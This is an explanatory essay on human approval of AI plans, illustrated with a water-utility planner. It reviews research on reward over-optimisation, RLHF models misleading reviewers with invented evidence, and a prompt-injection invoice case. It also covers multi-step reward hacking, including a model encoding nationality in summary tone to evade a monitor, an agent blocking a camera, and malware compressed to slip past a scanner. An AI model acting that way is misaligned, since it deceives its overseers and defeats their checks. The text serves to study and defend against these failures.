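*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how approval changes as answers are optimised harder against a prediction of it. *Over-optimisation* means raising a predicted score so far that the quality it is supposed to predict gets worse. Collecting enough human judgements to track this would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of these judgements to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained answers to score well with a proxy, and checked how the gold model scored them.

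They measured the strength of the search by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which describes how far a new distribution of outputs has moved from the base distribution. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

An output that scores higher than a fraction u of the base distribution becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be submitted, because any of the n candidates could be this output and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the winning candidate, log u averages −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 3.6 for 100 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so very large increases in n move the distribution only a little further.

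The gold score under best-of-n followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of KL, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and moved much further from the base distribution for the same gain.

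The gold score can decline slowly under best-of-n. If it peaked at 100 candidates, then by the formula it would not fall back to its starting level until about five million. But a utility that stopped at the peak by luck would not know it had, because the proxy score keeps rising with more candidates and with more training.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors can't explain why the gold score falls, because such errors only make it rise more slowly than the proxy score. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

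Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. An engineer who gives one verdict every evening would take more than five years to reach 2,000. The number needed for water plans might be higher or lower than the number needed for written answers.

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such training follows much the same curve, using verdicts from the language model GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate the problem.

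The other extension concerns how much search a given amount of feedback can support, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. A set of M comparisons can mention at most 2M different outputs, and it gives no information about the rest. Even a perfect search therefore can't do better than find the best of those 2M, which for normally distributed quality is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. In full, the gain is at most

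σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in true quality and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given request. Once the KL passes roughly log(pM), more search adds no real quality and risks exploiting the errors. If every comparison is relevant, doubling the feedback from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 3%.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates for each request. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score each proxy could reach grew very slowly. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment gives stronger evidence against rapid growth than for the exact formula. The pattern held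 when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also report that other researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain outputs pessimistically. They cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy of a similar selection model, in which an agent's pursuit of a goal across a large space of outcomes probably ends in catastrophe.

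These experiments measure the gap between the reviewer's predicted and actual judgments, which the engineer's live veto can partly close. Because the gold model's output is correct by definition, they don't measure what happens when a search finds plans that the engineer herself misjudges.

### Training that makes people's errors more frequent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people as reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and compared how well people could judge the output before and after this training.

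In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

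For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

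Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading experiments and by 14.3 points in programming, while the share of correct output barely changed. The rate of false approvals, measured on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose from

- 41.0% to 65.1% for reading, with the reward model built for the task
- 46.7% to 70.2% for reading, with the general reward model
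- 29.6% to 47.9% for programming.

The student reviewers spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained reading models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their tests. One such program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

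#### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that much of this might come from a faulty set-up. The reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training was given a passage cut to 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Because it had little chance to learn to answer correctly, it could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing.

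They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both systems the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but perhaps not why its accuracy originally fell.

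Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they reran only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

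Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique. They say that many companies cut long texts in training. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model because a real person with limited time can't check every answer against a long article.

The critics seem right that this was not a typical training run, and the original paper should have described the missing text. But the case the reply identifies matters for approval, because the engineer's charts leave out sediment and motor wear just as the reward model's input left out the story. If neither the planner nor the person rating it has the information that separates good plans from bad, training can improve only how the plans look. The repaired experiment suggests that training on approval can improve the plans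 themselves when that information is available. So a utility should worry more about training on the engineer's verdicts about water quality, which the engineer can't see, than on verdicts about tank levels.

### A search that did not find the exploit

A system under pressure to score well does not always find an available trick for raising its score. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in October 2026 with a language-model agent that designed machine-learning systems and gave reasons for its designs. An automatic verifier checked the reasons. If the agent said a piece of data was important, the verifier removed it, retrained the system and measured how much accuracy fell. The agent's score was the average over all its reasons.

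Because the verifier's score is an average over the agent's reasons, an agent that gives one safe reason can score better than one that gives eight, some of which make no difference. In Lee and colleagues' earlier configuration, the score's contribution to the search never exceeded 9% of the typical variation in accuracy, far too little to test whether the agent would exploit this. They then raised the score's weight until, on two of the six tasks, its contribution was about 42 and 64 times that variation. Even at the highest weight, the agent did not give significantly fewer reasons.

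When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told the agent to give fewer reasons, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. They therefore describe its failure to find the trick as "largely structural" and don't take it as evidence that the verifier is robust. The feedback never mentioned the number of reasons, and no search included more than 38 proposals.

That reading fits the arithmetic of the burnt-out motors. A random search of 38 candidates would find a 1-in-1,000 plan less than 4% of the time. A utility that tests its planner on a few dozen candidates and sees no damage has therefore learned little about what the planner will choose from 10,000.

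The results were more worrying in a different test, where the agent could query the verifier before committing itself and tended to keep reasons that passed. On a credit-scoring task, the share of reasons that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on fresh data fell by about half. Lee and colleagues caution that a special rule for small designs may account for part of the fall. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work with a similar result in systems that propose changes to themselves. The scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

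### Limiting the search

#### Fewer candidates

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer plans. If a share p of the base distribution is harmful, the chance that best-of-n picks a harmful plan is at most n × p, however misleading the scores are. Cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to ten reduces the risk of a burnt-out motor from 63% to 1%, and the saving from a sound plan from £229 to £109.

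Limiting the search does more harm when ordinary plans are useless, because ten candidates from a language model will rarely include a plan that no person would have thought of. The limit also gives little protection if developers have already trained the proposer on reviewers' approvals.

#### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the score, so the system maximises the average score minus λ × KL. A larger λ keeps the system closer to the base distribution. The best solution multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

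This allows a smooth trade-off, but the penalty is weak against rare plans with very high scores. If all sound plans score the same and the plans that burn out the motor score 5λ higher, the probability of a motor-burning plan rises from 0.1% to 13%. If they score 10λ higher, it rises to 96%. The penalty therefore works well only when the engineer's errors are modest, although the utility needs it most when they are large.

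A limit on the KL itself has a related weakness. Best-of-6 has a KL of about 0.96 and picks a motor-burning plan 0.6% of the time. Another method with the same KL could pick one 21% of the time, by raising the probability of the harmful plans and leaving most of the distribution alone. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare search methods. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early and gave no better gold score for a given KL, though they noted that this result might depend on the training settings.

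#### Quantilisers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantiliser*, a search that doesn't always take the best plan. It ranks the plans in the base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to its original probability.

The remaining plans originally had a total probability of q. To make the total 1 again, the quantiliser multiplies each one's probability by 1/q, and it gives every other plan a probability of zero. So no plan or group of plans becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harmful plans make up a share p of the base distribution, the quantiliser picks one with a probability of at most p/q. Likewise, the expected damage in pounds is at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn at random from the base distribution.

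With p = 0.1% and q = 1%, the risk is at most 10%. The water system could generate 10,000 plans, keep the 100 with the highest scores and submit one of them at random. About ten of the 100 would burn out a motor. If the system submitted the top plan instead, that plan would almost certainly burn out a motor. But with random selection, a sound plan saves about £190 on average rather than £272.

The bound needs no assumption about the engineer's errors, which can have heavy tails or favour harmful plans to any degree. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. It limits only the average change in log-probability, so a small group of plans can become hundreds of times more likely.

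Best-of-n offers the same kind of protection. It makes no plan more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same 10% ceiling on risk, and its actual risk in this example is 9.5%. For the same ceiling, the quantiliser gets slightly more value from a sound plan, about £190 instead of £177. Its more practical advantage is that the utility can set the limit separately from the number of plans it generates.

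A 10% chance of losing £2,000 is still too high for a saving of this size. Drawing from the top 10% instead lowers the risk to 1% and the saving from a sound plan to about £124. The average result is then £103, better than any row of the table above, but the utility can calculate this only if it has some idea of how common and how costly the harmful plans are.

The guarantee is weak if the base distribution is risky, and a year of training on the engineer's approvals may have made p large before the quantiliser starts. The bound also applies only to a single draw. At 10% a night, the chance of at least one burnt-out motor in 30 nights is 96%. Redrawing until the engineer approves adds selection that the bound doesn't cover.

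Quantilisers are least useful for the problems that seem to most need a powerful AI. If only one plan in a million would solve a problem, drawing from the top 1% will almost always miss it. For a good chance of finding it, q has to be close to one in a million, but then the ceiling p/q on the probability of a 1-in-1,000 harm is far above 100%. With q that small, the bound can keep harm unlikely only if harmful plans are much rarer than good ones.

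## Choosing whether to approve single steps or whole plans

The engineer could approve tonight's plan as a whole, or the system could ask her before every pump start and valve movement. A single step is quicker to read, but she may not be able to tell from it what the step is for or how it will combine with others. The brown-water plan, for example, lets one tank run low, fills another early and opens a valve between two districts. She has approved each of these operations many times, and only the combination reverses the flow in the old iron main.

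A whole plan shows the three operations together, so a reviewer can at least consider how they interact. But the plan may also list 60 other operations, and it may change while it is running. If a pump fails overnight and the city's control system starts a different one, the system is no longer following the plan that the reviewer approved.

Small steps aren't always easy to judge either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that agents' approval prompts show commands but not what they will do to a user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in the study.

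*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow for plans that may change. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for important choices the plan leaves open, and asks the user about them before doing any work that depends on the answers. If a tool fails or the agent has to depart materially from the plan, it reviews those changes before reporting back. The user gets a fuller account but no chance to refuse the changes, because the agent has already made them. An agent for a water system would have to stop and ask again before making a material change, so someone would have to be awake to answer.

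### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reviewer needs to see when the harm comes from a combination of steps. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

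The researchers call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Their remedy, *consequence-oriented approval*, works as follows:

1. A recorder logs what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own description.
2. The system keeps a list of sources for every file. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them.
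3. Before an action with outside effects, a monitor works out the combined result of that action and the earlier steps. It compares this result with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".
4. The reviewer sees the original instruction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence stating the combined result, with links to the recorded events behind it.

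In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the sentence that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the reviewer has to judge whether this breaks the rule.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

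| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact details, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Giving reviewers more facts accounted for about three quarters of the fall in false approvals. The last two screens differ only in how they organise the same facts, and the evidence that better organisation helps is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced false approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests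 with either screen. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. They also warn that harmful requests would be much rarer in real use, so reviewers might get into the habit of approving.

In a separate test without reviewers, the monitor caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It caught 20% of cumulative violations when the researchers removed its running record of earlier steps, and 37.5% when it could not compare actions with the user's rule. When they let the monitor block actions automatically, the number of runs in which an agent did something harmful fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one language model and from 58 to 7 for another, while each completed four fewer harmless tasks.

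The monitor only checks rules that someone has written, and nobody at the water utility has written one against reversed flow, so it would let the brown-water plan through. But a screen that showed "water in the iron main will run backwards from 2 to 5 a.m." could help an engineer who knows about the sediment. Most computer models of water networks already calculate the direction of flow.

### Steps that prepare a later exploit

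In the invoice example, an outsider planted the instructions that led to the harmful combination. Training can also produce such combinations through *reward hacking*, in which a system scores high on the measure used in training by behaving in ways its designers did not want.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, the system takes one undesired action that earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In *multi-step reward hacking*, it follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the high reward.

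Suppose the water system also decides each evening which pressure sensor to take offline for servicing. Its reward is the money it saves, minus a penalty for low pressure at any working sensor. It could take the sensor at the top of a hill offline tonight and let the pressure there drop tomorrow. The engineer would see an ordinary servicing request and, a day later, a cheap plan that set off no alarms.

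The Google DeepMind researchers expect hacks of this kind to be harder to detect than single bad actions. There are many more possible sequences than single actions, and early steps can damage whatever people use to judge the later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations no human has experienced.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), changes the training so that the system has no incentive to learn these strategies, rather than trying to detect them. They presented it in a peer-reviewed paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

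### What MONA rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose, in situation sᵢ, the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action therefore gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA removes that part and maximises

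rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens later. Training optimises only one step ahead, but the system can still learn long plans because the overseer rewards steps that seem likely to help later. Farquhar and colleagues took this idea partly from Christiano's approval-directed agents.

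In the sensor example, suppose that servicing the most overdue sensor earns 8 points tonight, counting immediate reward and approval together. Servicing the hilltop sensor earns 6, because it isn't due yet. Tomorrow's plan will earn 10 points if the hilltop sensor is working and 15 if it is offline. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds tomorrow's points to tonight's, so it favours taking the hilltop sensor offline, by 21 points to 18. MONA leaves out tomorrow's points and favours the overdue sensor, by 8 to 6. This works even if the engineer doesn't suspect a trick, as long as she finds the hilltop request slightly less sensible than the alternative.

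MONA removes the incentive to prepare the exploit but not the incentive to use it. If lightning knocks the hilltop sensor offline, a plan that lets the pressure drop still earns 15 points unless the engineer marks it down.

#### Which quantities the system has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this using a causal diagram. Arrows run from each action to the situation it produces, and from that situation to the rewards and to later situations. A system has a *control incentive* over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

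In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the system has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. Under MONA, an action's score includes only the current step's two rewards, the immediate reward and the approval, so the system has an incentive to control those and the current situation sᵢ, but not any later situation or reward.

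An incentive to control the approval gives the system a reason to make the overseer think well of an action whether or not it is good, and the theorem doesn't solve this problem. The theorem also describes only what the training rewards, so it can't rule out a system that has acquired its own aims and pursues them over many steps.

#### How capable such a system could be

Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward a human expert would collect if she took over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues show that a system perfectly trained with MONA would then collect at least as much reward as the expert, whereas a system that imitated her could at best match her. At each step, the MONA system picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position to collect reward, and a standard result in reinforcement learning shows that choosing this way at every step can't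 lower the total.

They also show that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval comes from a forecast of the reward a perfect reward-maximiser would go on to earn. This is desirable only if the reward is right. With a flawed reward, a perfect maximiser would take the hilltop sensor offline, and the approval would favour the same action.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. They gave both methods the same feedback and varied whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

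#### Writing tests and then passing them

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

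Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. If the problem was to count something in a list, the model might test only the empty list, where the answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher measured reward than MONA, but the programs from MONA did better on high-quality tests that the model had never seen.

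In a 2025 interview, podcast host Daniel Filan asked MONA researcher David Lindner why the model trained with MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, since they are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner thought that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial tests at the start, and that the copy of the model that scored the tests probably had a slight preference for thorough ones. The team had not tried scoring the tests on correctness alone. So MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, but something else still had to favour good ones.

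#### Loan decisions without nationality

In the loan task, the same language model summarised each application and then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

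The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above this limit, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications from a teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described her finances favourably when she was Welsh and with suspicion when she was English.

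The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. Each method had five runs.

This result should worry anyone who relies on approving single steps. A person reading one of these summaries would have found nothing wrong, because the hidden signal mattered only in the next step.

#### A camera that the system can block

The third task takes place on a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The system earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the system can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both.

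The task is simple enough that the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the optimisation looked, from one to the full 50. To set the approval, they calculated how well a system that behaved as intended would do from each position, and sometimes added random errors.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the system pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons it learned to block the camera. Large errors in the approval made the one-step system less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon could still give good performance without hacking. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer still. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes, so the researchers recommend a cautious estimate.

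The researchers also used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time, and the network stopped doing so. MONA can therefore remove the hack from a system that has already learned it, as well as keep a system from discovering it.

These results support the central claim, but the researchers built all three tasks to make multi-step hacking easy to produce and observe. Lindner said the team had hoped for much more realistic tests, but that training language models over many steps was too difficult when the project began.

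### Why approval must not depend on later results

Checking what actually happens can improve the overseer's forecasts, but it can also bring the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. Although the optimisation still looked only one step ahead, the system learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy detected it.

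Removing later rewards from the formula achieves nothing if the approval still counts them. Suppose the utility judges tonight's servicing request by simulating tomorrow's plan and counting the result. The hilltop sensor's score then includes the extra five points again, and it wins by 21 to 18.

The researchers rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. An overseer who judges whether the action looks useful, without having to know how to finish the task, is nearly as safe and less restrictive. The researchers expect this will often be the right choice. A prediction market might forecast better, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a summary could bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. Approval based on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and approval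 based on real outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had argued in 2020 that an overseer's imagination can cause the same problem. If she approves an action because she mistakenly likes the outcome she imagines, she rewards a harmful long-term plan. Filan added that this happens only when the overseer foresees the attractive result but not what is wrong with how the system would achieve it. She would have no reason to reward the step if she didn't foresee the result, and she would object if she also saw how the system would achieve it. Lindner agreed, but found it hard to think of plausible cases apart from devices like prediction markets.

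The water engineer seems to be such a case. Her computer model forecasts the saving from reversing the flow, but not the brown water. Many professionals rely on models like this, and if they base their approval on the forecasts, MONA will protect them less well than it protected the designers of the loan task.

The ban on outcomes needn't be absolute. In an online discussion of the method, Rohin Shah, another of its authors, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. This would help avoid silly errors, such as rewarding a click on the wrong link.

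#### Supervising the process or the outcome

*Outcome supervision* scores the final result, and *process supervision* scores the steps that lead to it. MONA differs from process supervision as the term is usually used today, where developers score each step but still train the system to maximise the sum of the scores. According to Lindner, some researchers once used the term for exactly the idea behind MONA.

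The ordinary systems in the experiments received scores for their steps and still hacked their rewards. To get MONA's protection, a utility that scores each step also has to stop later rewards from counting towards earlier steps and keep later results out of the step scores.

Process supervision without these two precautions can make bad behaviour harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that learns to make money by sending out malicious software. The developers penalise the system whenever a scanner detects the code. If later profits still count towards the reward for each step, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the system is rewarded for compressing the code only if the overseer thinks that compression is useful in itself.

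Outcomes contain information that forecasts lack. Liang and others propose showing people the simulated results of an AI's actions before they rate those actions, which is meant to reduce flattery. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools. After brown water at breakfast, the utility should add flow direction to the engineer's charts. She will then judge later plans better, without the outcome directly entering the system's reward.

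### When a model supplies the approval

A practical version of MONA would probably need a reward model to predict the overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera task and used the original researchers' released data for comparison.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
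| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained one model to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he mostly ran each setting once. He points out that a system failing at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. He attributes the low rate of intended behaviour to insufficient training, and longer runs might produce either competence or hacking. The study is a small pilot by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

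The set-up also differs from the situation MONA is meant for. Training a model to predict hacking requires someone to label examples of it, which is easy when a box is blocking a camera. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise the hack.

### How large a step to approve

With MONA, choosing between steps and plans means choosing how large a unit to score. If the unit is a whole night's plan, reversing the flow in the brown-water plan is a single-step hack, which MONA does nothing to prevent. The plan produces its saving immediately, and the charts look fine.

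If the engineer approves each valve movement separately, opening the valve earns the system no credit for a saving that appears only after two other operations. The system then has no reason to assemble the harmful combination, unless she approves the movement because she expects the saving. But it also has no reason to assemble a harmless combination that saves money in a way she can't foresee.

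Single-step hacks appeared in the experiments too. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The model gained nothing by this because of the penalty for long programs. The three argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to spot and less damaging than hacks spread over several steps. This is plausible for a program that anyone can read, but less so if the charts don't show a step's harmful effect.

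The loss of good strategies is harder to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought it a poor example because commentators began to see its point once it was played. Some opening moves that computers have discovered would be better examples, since they make sense only after another ten moves or so. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

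Lindner was optimistic about how much capability would remain. He often recognises excellent research proposals that he could not have thought of himself, so a system trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. He did not think MONA was clearly better or worse than a quantiliser, and he wanted to see experiments comparing them.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. In Lindner's example, developers might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work rather than its result after a day. Developers can also let the optimisation look a few steps ahead, which usually makes the system more capable but also makes multi-step hacking more likely. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025,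 because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

The unit scored in training can differ from the unit a person approves. The utility could train its system on short groups of valve movements, each scored on the engineer's forecast of its usefulness, and still show her the whole night's plan before it runs. Scoring short groups would remove the reward for preparing a later exploit, and seeing the whole plan would give her a chance to notice operations that are harmless separately but not together. Her approval should cover only the plan she saw, so if a pump fails at two in the morning, the system has to wake her or fall back on a plan she has already approved for that case.

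## Measuring how many bad proposals the reviewer catches

Whether the engineer approves single valve movements or a whole night's plan, her veto protects the city only if she rejects the bad proposals. The utility's records show how often she approves proposals, but not how many bad ones she catches. Suppose she reviewed 1,000 plans, 20 of them bad, and approved 970, for an approval rate of 97%. The 30 she rejected could include all 20 bad plans or none of them.

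A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If it rises from 90% to 97% over a year, the system may be producing better plans or plans that only look better, or the engineer may have stopped reading them. The utility needs to know her *catch rate*, the share of bad proposals that she rejects. To calculate it, the utility has to know which proposals were bad. Complaints about brown water identify only the bad plans that did visible harm, and only if someone traces the harm back to the plan.

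### Planting known faults

The utility can get around this by planting faults itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call a planted error a "canary" and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of duties or retraining. For the water network, a test could work like this:

1. Specialists write plans with a known fault, and similar plans without one. Several of them judge each plan independently, and the utility keeps only the plans they agree about.
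2. The system mixes these plans with ordinary ones at random times and in the same format. The engineer knows that tests happen, but not when.
3. If she approves a faulty plan, the system stops it before it reaches the pumps.
4. The utility records the share of faulty plans she rejects and the share of sound plans she rejects, which is her *false-alarm rate*.
5. It calculates a range of uncertainty for both figures, separately for each kind of fault.

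The specialists' agreement matters because people often disagree about what counts as a fault, and a reviewer who "misses" a disputed fault may have a different opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by software agents as risky or not. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

False alarms matter because an engineer who rejects every plan has a perfect catch rate. *Signal detection theory*, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that check other models' recommendations, separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer tells bad proposals from sound ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects. If z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, then

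sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ · [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

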